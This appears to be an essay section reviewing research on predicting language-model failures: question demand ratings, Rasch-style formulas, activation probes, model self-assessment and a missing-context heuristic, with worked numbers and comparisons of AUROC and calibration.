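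Intuition is a poor guide to where language models fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. A person's sense that a task lies outside the training distribution may be no more reliable, which is a reason to ask how well a written rule can predict failure.

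### Building and scoring a predictor

Researchers build a success predictor in four steps.

1. Give the language model many questions with known answers, and record whether it gets each one right.
2. Describe each question by features that don't depend on the model's answer, such as its length.
3. Fit a rule that turns these features into a chance of success.
4. Test the rule on questions left out of step 3.

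AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks the questions, not whether its percentages are accurate. A predictor is calibrated if the model gets about 70% of questions right when the predictor gives them a 70% chance, and likewise for other percentages. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions collected by Zhou and colleagues correctly. A predictor that gave every question a 71% chance would be well calibrated on this collection, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Halving all of a good predictor's percentages would make it poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, after sorting the predictions into bands such as 60–70%.

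A predictor's measured accuracy also depends on which questions are left out of the fitting. A predictor fitted to hundreds of chemistry questions may have learned only that the model is bad at chemistry, and it will still do well on more chemistry questions. A stricter test leaves out whole tasks or benchmarks.

Exam designers have a much older method. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use its simplest form, the Rasch model, to make testing cheaper. The chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

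chance = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The predicted chance of a correct answer is 50% when a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The method estimates a question's difficulty from other models' answers to it, so it can't be applied to a question that no model has answered.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues rate the question itself, without reference to the training data. Their collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out which information is relevant, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, based on how unlikely the question is to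 have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a level-2 question and one in a thousand can answer a level-4 question. Five of the researchers rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes a possible circularity in using a language model to rate questions that test language models. GPT-4o, for example, might give high ratings to questions it tends to get wrong. It was the most predictable of the 15 models tested, but Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, was almost as predictable, so any such effect was probably small.

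To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the success rate at each level, fit a curve, and find roughly where it crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B's curve for knowledge of the natural sciences crosses at level 4.3. The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Larger models mainly had better knowledge, while reasoning models did better at logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, questions about other people's beliefs and intentions.

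#### From ratings to a chance of success

The simplest way to turn a profile into a prediction is to use a formula from the appendix. One of the rated questions is about a 58-year-old man. Its highest demand is 5, for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine. It is rated 4 for natural sciences, 3 on three scales, 2 on six, 1 on two and 0 on five. Suppose all of Llama's abilities are 4.3 and nobody could guess the answer.

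1. Subtract each demand from the matching ability. This gives −0.7 for applied sciences, 0.3 for natural sciences, and up to 4.3 for the scales with no demand.
2. Turn each difference into a chance with the Rasch curve. The results are 33% for applied sciences, 57% for natural sciences, then 79%, 91%, 96% and 99% for demands of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
3. Add the chance of guessing correctly, here zero, to make 19 numbers.
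4. Take the fourth root of each number, average the roots, and raise the average to the fourth power. The roots add up to 17.28, their average is 0.909, and the result is 0.68.

The formula therefore predicts a 68% chance of success. Under the same assumptions, it predicts 78% for an easier question about population, with no demand above 2.

The formula ranks the questions sensibly, but its percentages are hard to believe. If the model has only a one in three chance of meeting the question's demand for medical knowledge, its chance of answering correctly is unlikely to be twice that. The formula gives the model credit for abilities the question doesn't require. It also can't assign a probability above (18/19)⁴, or about 81%, to any question that can't be guessed. With the abilities measured for this Llama model, the formula had an AUROC of 0.82 but a calibration error of 13 percentage points.

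#### Familiar tasks and new ones

The main predictor uses the same 19 ratings in a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two that work from the question's wording. One is a random forest given the average embedding of the question's words, and the other is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. Neither compares the question with a training corpus. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate models.

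| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked successes above failures no better than the fine-tuned model did, though they were better calibrated. Some of the AUROC on those tasks must come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, rather than from telling questions apart within a task. The results are more impressive on new benchmarks, where the ratings still ranked a success above a failure about three times in four, with a calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

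The embedding predictor did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so it ranked failures above successes more often than not. It had presumably learned which words went with hard questions in some benchmarks, and those associations were misleading in others.

These predictors also have a training distribution, and here the researchers know exactly what it is. All three did worse on questions outside it, as Howard's rule would suggest. But the size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers described the questions, so being outside the distribution again did not determine how badly a predictor would do.

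The ratings' ability to predict failure also dropped more for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions are hard enough to make the strongest models fail. All 15 models are now old. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses the same scales to follow more recent progress, but warns that the collection has no question rated above 5, allows no tools, and has not been run on any Claude model. It is therefore uncertain how well these ratings would predict the failures of today's best agents.

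*Agent psychometrics* (2026) studies coding agents. Its predictions for new tasks were more accurate when they drew on the existing code, the tests and the reference solution as well as the problem statement. A forecaster won't have a reference solution for new work, which limits that part of the result. The study also found that an agent's ability is roughly the sum of the model's ability and that of its scaffold (or harness). A forecast for a bare model can therefore be badly wrong for the same model in a good harness, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

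### Activity before the first word of the answer

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predict failure from the model's internal activity, which question ratings don't use. They record this activity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and fit a linear probe to it. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, with weights chosen to separate questions the model got right from questions it got wrong.

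For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of problems, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the problem and 0.61 for one based on problem length alone. On programming problems, however, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe for one DeepSeek model, scoring 0.83 to the probe's 0.81.

The researchers also used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty for school students was already known. Probes of a model's activity predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Yet for the one model tested this way, the probe's estimate of its success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. Some of what makes a problem hard for this model is evidently different from what makes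 it hard for students. Rarity in the training data could explain part of the difference, but the probe doesn't identify a cause.

Longer reasoning made failures harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved from its low to its high reasoning setting, its accuracy on the three sets of mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe may have weakened because the outcome depends more on what the model goes on to write when it reasons for longer. Some of the information may still be present in a more complicated form, since a more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, though only 0.67 at the medium one.

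Even moderately accurate probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of their best single model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

### Confidence, subject area and weaker models

Asking the model how well it expects to do would be simpler. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tried this on 316 tasks made from 31 data tables. In a typical task, the model reads one person's answers to a health survey and estimates the chance that this person has diabetes. AUROC here measures how well these estimates rank people, as the chance that someone with the condition gets a higher estimate than someone without it.

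Four models received a description of each task and rated how well they would do. For three of them, the ratings had little or no relationship with performance. GPT-4o, the strongest, was a partial exception. More capable models may predict their own performance more accurately, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are old.

Subject area did not help much in predicting failure either. Ren and colleagues made extra tasks by hiding other columns of the same table and asking the model to predict them. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and differences between tasks within a table accounted for the rest. A user who found that the model could predict diabetes from a health survey would have learned little about its ability to predict another column of that survey. This counts against the common habit of describing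 a whole subject as inside or outside the training distribution.

The figure rose to 53% when the researchers divided each score by the score of a conventional program trained on the same data, which roughly corrects for how predictable a column is. So models were better at some subjects than others, but differences in difficulty mostly hid this.

The best predictor of performance was the spread of the model's risk estimates. A model that gives nearly everybody the same risk is probably not distinguishing between them. Spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across tables, and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o mini, tasks where the estimates had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. Calculating the spread requires the model's answers, though not the correct ones, so this is not strictly an advance prediction.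 Ren and colleagues caution that the tables are public and may have been in the training data, so the same signals might not work on data the models weren't trained on.

One model's results can also help predict where another will fail. Across the tables, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B shared about half their variation, and each model's scores matched the other's more closely than they matched the conventional program's. The difficulty of the data was therefore not the only thing that made a task hard for both models.

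*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar resemblance in the kinds of mistakes models make. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to label the errors that small Qwen models made on mathematics problems, then counted how often each label occurred. The 20 most common kinds of mistake made up similar shares of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors, although it made far fewer errors overall. The same was true among Llama models. The combined counts from three small models matched the large model's more closely than the counts from any single small model.

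The match within a model family predicts what kinds of mistake a model will make, but not which problems it will get wrong. If 30% of the errors of both a small and a large model are slips in algebra, the slips may still occur on completely different problems. The match would also be less interesting if Qwen and Llama models made the same kinds of mistake as each other, since any model could then be used to predict another's mistakes.

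### Missing context

The reader who objected to Howard's explanation proposed instead, based on long daily use of Claude, that models fail mostly because they don't have enough information about the situation and what the user wants. The reader therefore writes very long prompts that explain the problem, the dead ends already tried and why they failed. The reader reports that the model's work improves the closer the prompt comes to including everything the user knows.

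Suppose someone asks a model to "clean up" a table of survey results. This could mean fixing the layout, removing duplicates, correcting the spelling or dropping implausible answers. If the prompt leaves all four equally likely and the model picks one, it will do the wrong job three times in four, even if it does each job perfectly. One more sentence from the user, saying which job they want, would fix this without retraining.

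The heuristic makes at least three predictions. A failure should disappear when the user supplies the missing information and nothing else changes. Models should rarely fail on short, self-contained problems. And an agent left to collect its own context should do badly, because doing that well requires context it doesn't have at the start.

Good evidence supports the first prediction in some settings. Gemini 4 Argon did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning in the context, and GPT-4 got most base-9 sums right once the prompt contained 16 worked examples. But extra information doesn't always help. The models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test did no better with the solution algorithm in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues gave the large Qwen model five examples of mistakes with critiques, its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 84.0% on MATH, but only from 12.8% to 24.6%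 on the 2025 AIME competition. Five ordinary worked examples produced most of both gains.

The second prediction does much worse. Before testing any models, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o flag ambiguous questions, including those that lacked critical information, and they removed the worst. GPT-4o still got 29% of the remaining questions wrong, and o1 got 16% wrong. The filter was imperfect, but it is unlikely that so many exam questions lacked critical information. Claude Haiku 4.5 also always answered "Is 2+5=7?" incorrectly, although that question is complete. The reader was mainly describing research and programming, where often only the user knows much of the relevant information, and the heuristic may well be right about most failures there.

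The third prediction already looks outdated. Howard's interview appeared in March 2026, and by September agents were working out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by themselves. But an agent can discover a game's rules by playing it. To learn what a table's owner meant by "clean up", the agent would have to ask, because no amount of experimenting with the table would reveal it.

Missing context can also be used to explain a failure after the fact, because one can always say that the prompt should have included more. The reader speculates that even some foolish answers are correct solutions to the wrong task, because the model lacks the information that the user is an expert who will notice their flaws. That could be true, but it makes the missing-context explanation harder to refute. A forecaster could avoid this problem by showing the prompt to a competent stranger before the model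 is run, and predicting failure if the stranger would need to ask a question before starting.

#### Is this the training distribution again?

The reader concedes that the heuristic is arguably a version of the training-distribution story, adjusted for what a model learns from its context. The idea of a training distribution made up of tasks shows how the two are related. The chance of a given answer is a sum over all the tasks the prompt might be asking for:

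P(answer given prompt) = sum of P(task given prompt) × P(answer given task and prompt)

Missing context affects the first factor because it spreads the probability over tasks the user did not intend. Scarce training data mainly affects the second, because the model may do the right task badly. Context can also improve the second factor, for example by showing a method, so the effects of missing context and scarce training data overlap.

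The missing-context heuristic predicts failure on a common task with a vague prompt and success on a rare task with a full one, while a rule based only on how common a task is in training predicts the reverse. The base-9 experiments come closest to varying both context and familiarity. One worked example was nearly enough for GPT-4 to do the sums in base 8 but helped much less in base 9, so both factors mattered, at least for these sums.

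### Comparison with predictors based on training data

AUROC depends on the mix of questions, so scores from different tests don't show which predictor is better. On a test made up half of one-digit sums and half of olympiad problems, almost any measure of difficulty would score close to 1. Demand ratings scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, and so did a rule that ranks base 10 above base 9. But the rule had to separate only two tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they expected a gap, while the demand ratings had to rank questions from 63 tasks.

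A fair comparison would apply both kinds of predictor to the same answers from the same model. Nobody seems to have done this with real counts from a training corpus, and the nearest substitute is ADeLe's atypicality rating. When Zhou and colleagues removed atypicality, volume and the guessing score from their predictor, its average AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.827 on familiar tasks and from 0.747 to 0.731 on new benchmarks. The rarity rating therefore added very little to the difficulty ratings. However, the rating is only GPT-4o's estimate of how common each question is, and it correlated strongly with several of the other demands, which could have supplied the same information.

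Density scores can also be roughly compared with probes. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's uncertainty about the words of a prompt had a rank correlation of 0.07 with its accuracy. The probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted to the same model reached 0.64. The two studies used different problems, and the probe was trained on the model's past successes and failures, but so was Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-based predictor, which reached 0.47.

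Demand ratings and probes can predict failure without the training data, but they first need thousands of graded answers from the model. Counting how often a task occurs in a public corpus requires no graded answers and can be done before the model exists. Searches of post-training data have also shown that training data can explain particular failures well enough for developers to fix them.

The two approaches probably catch different failures. Ratings of reasoning and knowledge would be almost identical for ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13, so they would not predict GPT-4's trouble with 12, the rarer shift. Frequency gives no reason to expect trouble with a long calculation made of very common steps, but a rating for volume would flag it.

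Researchers could run a proper test on an open model such as Olmo 3, whose training data they can search. They could rate the demands of several thousand questions, count the training examples relevant to each, and check whether adding the counts to the ratings improves predictions of failure on benchmarks not used to fit the predictor.
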